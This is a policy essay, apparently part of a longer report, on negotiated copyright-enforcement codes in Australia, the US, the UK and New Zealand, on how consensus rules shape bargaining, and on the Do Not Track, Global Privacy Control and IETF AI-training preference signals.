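Village Roadshow and Foxtel filed the first applications in February 2016, seeking to block sites including SolarMovie and The Pirate Bay, and record companies followed with a case over KickassTorrents. The parties then argued over how to block the sites, as iTnews reported in *Australian piracy code could reappear in 12 months*. Providers wanted to use the domain name system, which translates a site's name into its address, while the film and television companies wanted them to block the addresses.

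The Federal Court granted the first orders in December 2016, in *Roadshow Films v Telstra*. It ordered the rights holders to pay providers A$50 for each domain name they blocked. The payment was small, but the judge had settled the type of question that the negotiators had failed to answer in 2012 and 2015.

### The American scheme

American record companies, film studios and internet providers did agree on costs. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011) created the Copyright Alert System, which began sending warnings in February 2013. It covered the residential customers of Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Time Warner Cable and Cablevision, five of the country's largest providers.

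Subscribers could receive up to six alerts. The first one or two were educational, and the next two required the customer to acknowledge them. At the fifth alert, the provider applied a "mitigation measure", such as a slower connection or a compulsory lesson on copyright, though it could waive the measure once. Before any measure took effect, the subscriber could ask for an independent review. The count reset after a year without a new report.

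The memorandum split two costs equally between rights holders and providers: the budget of the Center for Copyright Information, which oversaw the system, and independent reviews. The two sides also had equal numbers on the center's executive committee. Each party otherwise paid its own operating costs, according to *Voluntary Mechanisms for Addressing Online Infringement* (Grant, 2014), an account by a senior executive of the film studios' association. Rights holders therefore paid to find infringers and providers paid to warn them, which is the arrangement Foxtel wanted and Australian providers refused.

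Legal risk is the most likely reason for the difference. In 2011 nobody knew exactly what an American provider's policy for cutting off repeat infringers had to contain to keep its safe harbour, and a wrong guess could lead to very large damages. Australian providers had already won in court against the film industry.

The five American firms were also large enough to spread the cost of a processing system over millions of customers, whereas the Australian code covered companies with as few as 1,000. The American firms kept some control over their spending as well, because each ran its own alert programme, chose its own mitigation measures and agreed in advance on the number of notices it would handle.

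The memorandum did little to remove providers' legal risk. Under its terms, joining did not settle whether a provider had a proper termination policy, so rights holders could still sue a provider that sent every alert.

### Why the alerts ended, and what replaced them

The parties closed the system on 27 January 2017. The center called it a success and gave no reason for ending it. The film studios' association told *Variety* that the system had stopped a "significant number" of people from using pirated material, but was unlikely to change the behaviour of "a persistent group of hard-core, repeat infringers".

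Critics thought the penalties too weak. *In US, New Tactics To Combat Online Copyright Infringement* (Seidenberg, 2017) quoted Annemarie Bridy, a law professor, who argued that the system had little deterrent value because it never threatened to cut anyone off. France passed a law with a stronger penalty, requiring disconnection after a third notice, but in 2009 its Constitutional Council struck the penalty down, holding that only a court could restrict a person's access to the internet.

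Rights holders had already begun making private agreements with payment companies, advertising firms and domain name registries, under which these companies withheld their services from websites accused of infringement. Bridy objected that the accused sites had no serious opportunity to contest the accusation, whereas the alert system had given subscribers an independent review.

They also sued internet providers, including Cox, which was not among the five in the alert system. The music company BMG won $25 million from Cox after a court found that Cox had not seriously applied its own policy on repeat infringers. In a second case, brought by Sony and other record companies, a jury found in 2019 that Cox had wilfully contributed to the copying of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 a work. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld the finding of contributory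 infringement (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*).

The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026 and limited contributory liability to providers that induce infringement or sell a service tailored to it. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reported that providers are not liable if they fail to disconnect accused customers. That is correct but incomplete, because a provider that encouraged infringement could still be held liable.

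Sony had argued that such a narrow rule would make the statutory safe harbour pointless, since a provider that cannot be liable does not need protection. According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, the majority answered that the safe harbour only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, criticised the ruling. In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) replied that the ruling "did not bless piracy" and did not tell providers to ignore infringement.

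As a result, the record companies dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks. Both providers had been in the alert system when it closed. Van der Sar reported in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the provider RCN was asking a court to dismiss what it called the last major-label case of this kind. RCN alleged that the labels had filed the suit in 2019 as leverage in settlement talks with its sister company. The labels had not yet responded.

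This sequence hurt the rights holders. In 2011, uncertainty about the law helped them obtain a modest scheme that providers partly paid for. They later abandoned it for litigation and won large verdicts, but then lost the legal rule those verdicts rested on.

### The British schemes

Britain tried to settle the cost by law. The Digital Economy Act 2010 provided for a code under which internet providers would send warnings to customers on rights holders' behalf. The government decided that rights holders should pay 75% of the cost of the notices and providers 25%.

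The split produced no notices because the code never took effect. Cooke (2016) noted in *Australian three-strikes put on hold* that the entertainment industry meanwhile found it could get orders to block websites under existing copyright law. Blocking therefore replaced warnings in Britain as well as in Australia, even though a British statute had already addressed who would pay.

In July 2014 the government announced Creative Content UK, a voluntary programme that replaced the statutory one and under which providers agreed to forward educational notices to customers whose accounts had been used for infringement. The notices would explain where to find legitimate content and would not lead to a penalty. The government also paid for part of the programme's publicity campaign, which reduced the cost the two industries had to share.

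Providers were still preparing to send the first emails under this milder version in January 2017, two and a half years after the announcement and in the same month that the American alerts ended. *America's Copyright Alert System is wound down* (Cooke, 2017) contrasted the voluntary American scheme with the British one, which it attributed to an obligation in the 2010 Act. The threat of the Act may have helped persuade providers to negotiate, but they sent the emails under an industry agreement.

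### Whether warnings reduce infringement

The negotiators had little evidence of how well warnings worked. The American center was supposed to review the alert system's effect periodically, and early in 2014 it was preparing a public report. When the system closed, the two sides' statements gave no figure for how much infringement it had prevented. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Seidenberg he had seen "no evidence that CAS did anything useful". The center could see repeat reports against the same account, but a fall in those would not necessarily mean less piracy, because the system monitored only peer-to-peer sharing and a subscriber could avoid further alerts by switching to an illegal streaming site.

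Australia planned an independent evaluation 18 months after its scheme began, which never took place because the scheme did not start. Its negotiators had to rely on surveys. In a government-commissioned survey published in 2015, people who had consumed content illegally chose from a list the things that would make them stop:

| Possible reason to stop | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper legal content | 39% |
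| Better availability | 38% |
| Release in Australia at the same time as elsewhere | 36% |
| The possibility of a lawsuit | 23% |
| A provider's letter threatening to suspend their internet access | 21% |
| A provider's letter saying someone had used their account to infringe | 17% |
| A provider's threat to slow their connection | 17% |

The letter most like the code's first notice ranks near the bottom, and the code ruled out suspension, the most persuasive threat a provider could make. The figures are weak evidence because they record what people said would stop them, and people who want cheaper films have a reason to say that lower prices would. People may also underestimate how receiving a real letter would feel.

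A second survey, for the consumer group Choice, compared Australians before and after Netflix launched there in March 2015. Between November 2014 and the following September, when Computerworld reported the results, the share of people who regularly pirated content fell from 23% to 17%. The share who paid for content, per view or by subscription, rose from 46% to 59%. Choice credited affordable legal services. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of Netflix from the effects of two rival streaming services and the publicity around the *Dallas Buyers Club* case. But no provider had sent a notice under the code, so notices cannot have caused the fall in piracy.

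A drop of this size made the scheme less valuable to the rights holders just as the audit was making it look more expensive. Stanton drew the same conclusion from the providers' side in April 2016, saying that a year's pause would show whether the problem was still large enough to justify "a costly and complex scheme".

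## Consensus rules: what one refusal does

The Australian warning scheme stalled although nobody voted against it. Six years earlier, one company's refusal stopped a code on repeat infringers that New Zealand's internet providers had drafted, because their trade body could adopt a code only by unanimous vote. The decision rule sets how many parties must agree to adopt a code, and so whose refusal can stop it.

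### Unanimity, majority and consensus

Under majority rule, a text passes if more than half the voters support it, while unanimity requires the support of every voter. "Consensus" can mean unanimity or something looser. Coglianese explains that the American statute on negotiated rulemaking defines it as unanimous agreement, unless the committee unanimously accepts a lower threshold. Internet standards bodies use "rough consensus", which allows a group to proceed despite a few objections.

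People in the same talks may define consensus differently. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report a survey of people who had negotiated rules with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of these, 52% said that consensus had meant unanimity, while 36% described something looser, such as a text everyone could live with. Under the looser definition, a trade association can object to one clause to satisfy its members without abandoning the whole text.

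A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rule can matter. Five providers are choosing how strict a code should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and present practice is at 2. Their preferred levels are 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and each provider favours whichever option is closer to its own level. By majority vote they would settle on 6, because three of the five would oppose any move up or down. Under unanimity, the provider that prefers 3 would reject anything above 4, because 4 is as far from its preferred level as present practice is. If that provider preferred 2, no change could pass.

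That provider has the most power because it loses least if the talks fail. This would change if a regulator were certain to impose a code at 8. The provider that prefers 3 would then accept anything up to 8, but the provider that prefers 9 would reject anything lower, so the code would end up at 8. Unanimity therefore favours whoever is happiest with the fallback, which in most voluntary talks is present practice. The others can offer that party a concession elsewhere in return for its consent, but only if there is one it would accept.

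### New Zealand's section 92A

In 2008 a Labour government added section 92A to New Zealand's Copyright Act. It required every internet provider to have a policy for terminating a repeat infringer's account "in appropriate circumstances", according to the text in Out-Law News (2009). The Telecommunications Carriers' Forum, the telecommunications companies' trade body, joined user and professional groups in calling the section a "deeply flawed law" in *ICT Industry Moves To Address Copyright Confusion* (2008). But the forum began writing a code that providers could use as their policy.

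Its working party included the leading providers and InternetNZ, which manages the country's .nz domain names. They negotiated with representatives of the music, film and software industries, who had no vote on the result. The forum's board had five seats for telecommunications companies (*Annual Report 2008/09*, 2009). Telecom, Vodafone and TelstraClear held one each, and the smaller companies shared the other two. Because the board had to be unanimous, each large provider could veto a deal between its own industry and another.

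The forum published its draft on 4 February 2009, just over three weeks before the section was due to take effect. It complained in *TCF Releases Draft ISP Copyright Code for Public Consultation* (2009) that the law left both "repeat infringement" and "appropriate circumstances" open to many interpretations. The NZ Herald reported that providers wanted a mediator, so that they would not have to judge their own customers, and wanted copyright owners to pay some of the costs.

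Opponents blacked out their websites, and more than 10,000 people signed an online petition. On 23 February the prime minister, John Key, postponed the section until 27 March to give the industries time to agree on a code. Key said the government would suspend the section if they did not (RNZ, 2009). Before the announcement, a provider that refused the code would still have had to obey a vague law, but afterwards a provider that disliked the law could help to stop it by refusing the code.

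By 13 March TelstraClear, the country's third-largest telecommunications company, had refused. The blog post *Draconian New Zealand Copyright Law Foundering?* (2009) reported the unanimity requirement and the company's reasons. TelstraClear thought any code would only tidy up a badly drafted law, which was not the forum's job, and that Parliament should repeal or amend the section. Its head of corporate services, Matthew Boland, told the NZ Herald that an "unprecedented large reaction" from customers had influenced the decision. Customers feared losing their connections over unproven accusations.

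Key's promise removed the main deterrent to refusing, but it may not have caused the refusal, since TelstraClear had never been keen on the code. The company may also have had interests outside New Zealand. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that a similar law in Australia would cause problems for TelstraClear's parent company, Telstra.

On 23 March the cabinet decided that the section would not take effect. In *Government to amend Section 92A* (2009), the commerce minister, Simon Power, blamed uncertainty about how the section would work and did not mention TelstraClear. The two industries were also still bargaining. According to a US embassy cable, *Update On Nz Copyright Law Section 92a* (2009), they disagreed on the fees copyright owners would pay and on whether cutting off a customer should take one month or two. The cable calls these points "minor", but its named informant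 worked for the film industry, which wanted the law to survive.

Public opposition had also grown. The forum received 45 submissions on its draft, and InternetNZ's *Copyright Code submissions back repeal of 92A* (2009) found that they overwhelmingly supported repeal. TelstraClear's refusal ended the prospect of a forum code, but a commentator on Scoop pointed out that the other providers could have carried on as an unofficial group. The forum said in IT Brief's *common sense on copyright* that it stopped work only when the government suspended section 92A. TelstraClear's refusal had so much effect because the government had made the law depend on the talks succeeding.

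Keith Davidson, InternetNZ's executive director, objected that this gave the decision to a limited group of copyright owners and a few providers. The section also applied to any business that gave its staff internet access, and those businesses had no seat on the board. An opposition MP had earlier proposed a bill under which the section could start only once the minister, who answered to Parliament, had approved a code, but the governing National Party refused to let Parliament consider it.

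### The law that replaced it

Power planned for five copyright specialists to redraft the section and for a new law to be in force by the end of 2009. In December 2009 the government announced that it favoured a scheme in which providers would pass on notices from copyright owners (*Govt favours three-notice procedure for s92A*, 2009). Parliament did not pass the Copyright (Infringing File Sharing) Amendment Act until April 2011. It took effect that September, two and a half years after the original section was due to start.

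The new regime settled in law the points the industries had failed to agree on. Copyright owners would pay providers up to NZ$25 for each notice, and the Act fixed the minimum time between notices. After a third notice, an owner could take the account holder to the Copyright Tribunal, which could award up to NZ$15,000. The Act also allowed a court to suspend an account for up to six months, but the government did not bring that power into force.

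TelstraClear got part of what it had wanted, a law based on proof rather than accusation. A tribunal replaced termination by the provider, though the tribunal would presume that a notice was correct unless the account holder gave reasons to doubt it. Copyright owners lost the threat of disconnection but gained a procedure that no provider could veto.

Rights holders made little use of the law. In its first decision, in January 2013, the tribunal ordered an account holder to pay NZ$616.57 for sharing songs. The record industry brought the early cases, while the film studios considered the fee too high and sent no notices. Shane Alcock and Richard Nelson, computer scientists at the University of Waikato, compared the traffic of one provider's customers before and after the law took effect. Peer-to-peer traffic fell, but customers used other services that could hide file sharing more. The comparison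 covers only one provider and a few months, so it cannot show how much infringement the law prevented.

### When the talks go on without the objectors

TelstraClear could stop the code because the forum needed its vote. If a group leaves talks whose convenor does not need its agreement, it gives up its influence over the text, and the remaining parties can finish the text without it.

In early 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened talks called Licences for Europe, with one working group on text and data mining. Researchers and libraries wanted to discuss a copyright exception. They argued that a subscriber who may read an article should be free to analyse it by computer without a second licence. But the Commission had asked the group to look for solutions in licensing, so the exception was not up for negotiation. In May 2013 organisations representing researchers, libraries,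 open-access publishers and technology firms withdrew.

The talks ended that November with ten pledges from industry. Scientific publishers promised to let subscribers mine journals at no extra charge. This was a real concession, but it covered only non-commercial research, and the publishers could still set the terms.

The researchers got more from legislation. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows research organisations and cultural institutions to mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers cannot remove that right by contract. The walkout prevented the Commission from presenting the publishers' pledge as something researchers had agreed to, but it may not have led to the directive's provisions, since many groups lobbied in the six years between the two.

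The researchers left even though they disliked the existing law, which we would not expect from the example of the five providers. They were betting that legislators would offer them more than the publishers would. A group without that prospect would have had more reason to stay and negotiate the licence terms.

American privacy groups made a similar choice in talks on commercial facial recognition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, opened those talks in February 2014. The advocates wanted companies to get people's consent before using the technology to identify them. They raised the extreme case of a business identifying by name a stranger walking down a public street. The industry representatives would not accept a consent requirement even there, and in June 2015 advocates from nine organisations, including the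 EFF, left the talks.

The remaining participants published best practices a year later. These encouraged companies to tell people about their use of facial recognition but did not require consent, and no company had to adopt them. By walking out, the advocates gave up any chance of improving the text, though after sixteen months of talks they had little reason to expect much.

Privacy groups also had a better fallback in one state. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before collecting face scans. Facebook users sued under that law in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Washington State passed a law on biometric data in 2017. When Facebook settled, Congress had passed no general law on commercial facial recognition, so people in most states had neither a binding rule nor a code that privacy groups had accepted.

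### What the American evidence shows

Negotiated rulemaking provides the best measurements of what seeking consensus achieves, because American agencies also write ordinary rules, which can serve as a comparison. Coglianese found that agencies had announced 67 negotiations by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had led to final rules, agencies had abandoned 13 before any consensus could develop, and 19 were pending. EPA had completed 12, more than any other agency, so Coglianese compared those with EPA's other rules.

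| Measure | EPA's 12 negotiated rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time to finish | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share with a court challenge | 50% (6 rules) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes |

The times for ordinary rules come from a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, which covered 150 of the agency's more substantial rules. It also found that four negotiated rules took 778 days on average, eleven months less than ordinary rules. Coglianese timed all 12 negotiated rules and found a saving of about three months. The saving disappeared when he added three unfinished negotiations and assumed they would end in December 1996. The method favoured negotiation, because it timed negotiated rules only from the agency's announcement of the talks and left out earlier preparation.

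Supporters had also promised fewer lawsuits. Many officials and scholars believed that opponents challenged 80% of EPA's rules in court, but Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Court records showed 411 cases for 1,568 rules between 1987 and 1991, a rate of 26%. Among 220 significant rules on air pollution and waste issued between 1980 and 1991, the rate was 35%.

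Philip Harter disputed both findings. FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes Harter as the principal architect of the statute, so Harter had both unusual knowledge of the process and a stake in the answer. According to Freeman and Langbein's summary, Harter said that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32%, and also argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched the text the negotiators had agreed on, so the agency's changes might have provoked the lawsuits.

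Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research. The dispute about time depends partly on when a negotiation begins, and more than one date is reasonable. The argument about lawsuits is easier to test against individual cases. Negotiators working on a rule for wood furniture coatings agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had not been at the table challenged the listing. In a negotiation on asbestos in schools, an industry association signed the final, limited consensus statement and later sued. Harter's point probably explains some of the lawsuits, but not these.

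Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes litigation. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% risk of being challenged as a significant ordinary rule, six or more of the twelve would be challenged by chance about one time in five. The same calculation gives much stronger evidence against the supporters' claim that negotiation reduces litigation. A federal review in 1993 said that negotiation had cut the rate of challenges to 20%, and at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

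In a survey by Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein, which Freeman and Langbein report, interviewers spoke to more than 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and then put the same questions to participants in six ordinary ones. The negotiators were more satisfied with the final rule, even after the analysis allowed for how much the rule benefited their own organisations. Nearly 20% of the participants in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, while none of the negotiators said this. Litigation rates were about the same for both kinds of rule.

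Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation makes a rule more legitimate, but they define legitimacy as acceptability to the people who helped develop the rule, which leaves out everyone else. The interviews also came mostly from talks that had succeeded. Coglianese noted that only six of the 101 first-round respondents came from the one failed negotiation. Kerwin and Langbein had also dropped a controversial negotiation on protecting farm workers from pesticides because its participants were hard to locate. One party had walked out of those talks, and the rule took 2,528 days, longer than any other negotiated rule Coglianese studied.

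The burden fell more heavily on environmental groups. Deciding whether to join was difficult for 42% of environmental representatives and 23% of business representatives. Environmental groups reported spending half of their available resources on the talks, compared with an average of 26% for all participants. They were also much more likely than business to think they had little or no influence, though the survey found the same gap in ordinary rulemaking.

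Together, these studies make it very doubtful that negotiating rules saves much time or litigation, and they give fairly good evidence that people who negotiate a rule like it better and learn more from the process. They do not show that negotiated rules are better for the public. Neither Coglianese nor Kerwin and Langbein measured whether firms complied more readily with rules they had helped to write, although better compliance is one of the main arguments for seeking consensus.

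### When consensus is worth the price

The case for consensus is stronger for a voluntary code than for a regulation, because a voluntary code binds only the firms that sign it. If the other members of the New Zealand forum had outvoted TelstraClear, the company could have declined to apply the code.

One refusal need not stop the others from signing. In Dawson and Segerson's model, a code can survive with only some firms in it. A forum could publish a text that most members support, list the firms that accept it and let the others explain why they do not. This would work poorly where customers can easily move to a firm that has not signed. For example, an internet provider that cut off repeat infringers might just send them to a rival.

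Unanimity can also make an agreement look more widely supported than it is, because only the negotiating parties have to agree. Parties that want a deal may drop whatever the most reluctant member dislikes, and the resulting code may be too weak to satisfy the outsiders whose complaints started the talks. These drawbacks are justified when the parties will have to carry out the code themselves and need each other's knowledge to write it, but not when one of them profits from delay and there are no consequences if the talks fail.

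A convenor can weaken the veto that a consensus rule gives each side by choosing a fallback that neither side likes. In 1991 EPA proposed a 70% cut in sulphur emissions from a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon, averaged over 30 days. Compliance would have cost the owners an estimated $2 billion, but environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. Both sides had reason to look for something better, and EPA could act without them. After two months of talks, the two sides agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a full year, which EPA adopted. Five water and irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity but had taken no part in the deal challenged the rule in court and lost.

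## Technical signals for Do Not Track and AI crawlers

Internet standards bodies can overrule a lone objector, which New Zealand's telecommunications forum could not do, but two of them have still struggled to agree on a signal for refusing an online practice. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) spent seven years on Do Not Track, a browser setting for refusing online tracking, and closed the work in 2019 without a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began work in January 2025 on a way for websites to refuse AI training, and has missed its deadlines in 2025 and 2026.

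### What a signal does

A machine-readable signal is a short line of text that one computer sends or publishes for others to read automatically. It states a preference but does not block anything. The signal works only if both sides agree on what it means and the recipient has a reason to obey it, such as a law, a contract or the fear of losing access.

| Signal | Sender | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
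| Do Not Track | Browser, with each request for a page | `DNT: 1` | The user objects to tracking |
| Global Privacy Control | Browser, with each request for a page | `Sec-GPC: 1` | The user refuses the sale or sharing of personal data |
| Robots.txt | Website, in a public file | `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /` | OpenAI's training crawler should stay away from the whole site |
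| AI Preferences (draft) | Website, in robots.txt or with each page | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y` | No AI training, but search engines may list the page |

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Website owners have used robots.txt to direct crawlers since 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022.

### What "tracking" meant

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission backed a Do Not Track mechanism in December 2010, and Mozilla added the setting to Firefox early in 2011. No rule specified how websites should respond to the signal, so the W3C set up a working group that September to write one.

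Advertising companies wanted the Do Not Track signal to stop them choosing ads based on a person's browsing history, but they wanted to keep collecting the data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting and keeping records of browsing across unrelated sites, with narrow exceptions for needs such as security. Browser makers also disagreed. Mozilla wanted the signal to express a choice the user had made, Microsoft was willing to make that choice for the user, and Google both made a browser and sold advertising.

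Suppose a shoe shop, a newspaper and a health site all carry code from the same advertising network. Advertisers interpreted Do Not Track as letting the network log a person's visits to all three but not use the log to show that person shoe ads, while advocates interpreted it as barring the network from keeping the combined log. The group's drafts largely exempted a site's data about its own visitors. Advertising networks complained that this favoured large sites, which could learn a lot about people without following them elsewhere.

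### The default and the departures

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main American advertising coalition, promised to honour the Do Not Track browser signal. Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. The alliance replied that a default expressed Microsoft's preference, not the user's, and that its members could ignore the signal. Yahoo said it would. Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track specification, changed the widely used Apache web server to discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

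The default determined how much the advertisers stood to lose. Honouring the signal would cost them little if only a few people turned it on, but a default would apply to nearly every user of a leading browser. In terms of the settlement inequality, Microsoft had raised L after the advertisers made their offer.

In July 2013 the group's chairs refused to adopt the advertisers' text as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped develop the signal, resigned at the end of the month because he saw no path to agreement, and the advertising alliance withdrew in September. Congress had passed none of the bills that would have made the signal binding, so the advertisers lost little by leaving.

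The remaining members defined tracking as collecting data on a person's activity across separate contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. This was closer to the advocates' interpretation, but few companies adopted it. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, saying that too few companies had deployed the specification and that it saw no sign of planned support.

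California passed a law in 2013 that required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored them.

### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched the Global Privacy Control. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but its designers did not have to negotiate a definition with advertisers. California's privacy law already gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and rules issued that August required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. In November, voters extended the right to cover "sharing" data for advertising across sites.

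The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022 to settle allegations by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Since January 2026 the state's rules have required businesses to show visitors whether they have processed it. From 1 January 2027 another California law will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal. Users will decide whether to turn it on, which avoids a repeat of the quarrel over Internet Explorer. About a dozen American states now require businesses to respect signals of this kind.

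Even Do Not Track gained some force where a general law supported it. In 2023 a Berlin court held that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored the signal, because European data protection law lets people use automated means to object to the processing of their data.

A legal duty has not produced full compliance, however. Researchers at Wesleyan University sent the Global Privacy Control signal to thousands of websites between December 2023 and April 2024 and checked the records sites keep of visitors' opt-outs. Fewer than half of the sites with such records updated all of them.

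### The AI Preferences group

The IETF approved the charter of its AI Preferences group on 7 January 2025. The charter, published on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, called for a vocabulary of preferences and a way to attach them to content. It ruled out work on technical enforcement and auditing AI training. The deadline was August 2025, partly because governments were about to require technical means of opting out, as the chairs explained in the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025). They also warned that a preference is not legally enforceable on its own.

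The group adopted two drafts, one defining the vocabulary and the other setting out how a site could attach preferences through a `Content-Usage` line. The first vocabulary had a broad category, originally called text and data mining and later "automated processing", with narrower ones for AI training and generative AI training. It treated search separately, so a site could refuse AI uses and still appear in search results.

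The broad category mattered most in Europe, where the copyright opt-out covers text and data mining as a whole. In the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), one participant argued that European copyright holders needed a category about as broad. A co-chair, Suresh Krishnan, pointed out that a catch-all lets a site refuse everything and then allow only the uses it understands. The digitalmedusa blog objected in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that a broad refusal could also block summaries, translations and assistants that people rely on.

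A proposed "AI use" category caused more disagreement. It would cover AI systems that draw on a page when answering a question, without training on it. According to Open Future (2026), the policy organisation of Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's two editors, several vocal participants considered the category too broad and generally wanted to limit the vocabulary to training.

In September 2025 the chairs issued a "last call", the final request for objections before a group submits a document for approval, but it failed. A few days after it ended, Mike Bishop, the IETF official who oversees the group, moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the IETF's history of the group. In their slides for the next IETF meeting in Zürich, the chairs admitted that they had not realised how strongly people disagreed, though they still thought consensus on training was possible.

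### How the drafts divided the uses

The Zürich meeting in October 2025 produced a new approach, which the chairs described in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They argued that AI is a technique, so a preference about AI is like a preference about whether a programmer may use Python, and that publishers should instead state which purposes they accept. The new categories were producing foundation models (large general-purpose models), generating AI output, and search, which the draft treated as a kind of AI output.

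The argument has some merit, since search engines already use AI to rank pages. It also suited search companies. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes the change as a shift from input-based to output-based categories. Under the output-based categories, a search company could use AI in its search engine as long as the results met the definition of search.

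Publishers and others criticized the details at the IETF meeting in Montreal that November. Several wanted search treated separately, and the editors agreed. Nate Hake, who runs a small travel blog, argued that a link was not a fair exchange for a publisher's material if almost nobody clicked on it.

By March 2026 the chairs had removed the most contentious terms and were aiming for a "minimum viable product", according to the minutes published by the IETF (2026). The April 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covered only training and search.

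Suppose a publisher allows search but refuses training, and a search engine answers a user's question by summarising the publisher's article. Under the October 2025 draft, the publisher could refuse the summary as AI output. Under the smaller core in the April 2026 draft, the summary counts as neither training nor search, because it does not train the model and the definition of search excludes summaries. The publisher has no way to object, and the search company may choose its own default.

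Publishers pressed this point at the Toronto meeting that month. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), supporters of a category for AI use cited data indicating that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic, significantly affecting small publishers' visitor numbers. They also worried that mangled recipes and incorrect travel itineraries could harm their brands. An opponent replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

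The next draft, in August, still had two categories. Keller and Thomson restored AI use in September, after another interim meeting.

| Version | Categories | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts, to September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search | Rights holders, who could refuse uses that nobody had yet thought of |
| October 2025 | Foundation models, AI output, search | Search companies, which could use AI internally; publishers could still refuse summaries |
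| April and August 2026 | Training, search | AI developers, whose summaries and assistants fell outside both categories |
| September 2026 | Training, AI use, search | Publishers, who regained a way to refuse summaries |

The definition of training narrowed over the same period. The April draft covered any model that "can generate content". The September draft by Keller and Thomson leaves out models that perform only non-generative tasks, even if they are capable of generative ones. A developer could therefore train a spam filter on a page whose owner refused training. Some participants in Toronto had warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for one purpose and later uses it to generate text. The September definition would probably cover the later use, but the company would already have trained the model on the page.

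The September version also gives search priority over the other categories. A site that sends `train-ai=n, search=y` still allows a search company to train models on its pages if it uses those models only for search. This addresses a concern raised in March that publishers who opted out of AI training would lose their place in search results. A small site that depends on Google for its readers could hardly risk using a signal that might have this effect.

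The definition of AI use excludes material that the user provides directly, and the group has not decided whether pasting a link counts as providing the page. If it does, an assistant could fetch and summarise any page a user links to, whatever preference the site expresses. Hake sent three scenarios on this question to the IETF mailing list in August, and participants were still arguing about uses on behalf of users in October.

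Neither specification was ready by the August 2026 deadline. The group had met in Vienna in July, and the September draft carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. Before the San Francisco meeting in November, the co-chair Mark Nottingham was asking for proposals on unresolved issues and polling members about another meeting in February 2027.

### The developers' own signal

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared training opt-out, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses the ordinary robots.txt format, except that the line that normally names a crawler names a purpose instead. A site can therefore address several companies with one rule.

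The proposal covers roughly what the chairs had thought could win consensus. It mostly omits AI use, the category publishers had spent a year trying to keep. One exception is that Google will also apply the signal to "grounding", which means supplying its Gemini models with web pages to base an answer on, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will stop recognising two older opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

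The signal may make a broader agreement harder to reach. Developers can now show regulators a working opt-out without conceding anything on AI use, much as Australia's blocking law gave rights holders a remedy without an agreement on warnings. 久遠 (2026) reported in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* that Google has described the signal as consistent with the EU's code for AI developers. OpenAI calls its participation voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, so it could presumably withdraw.

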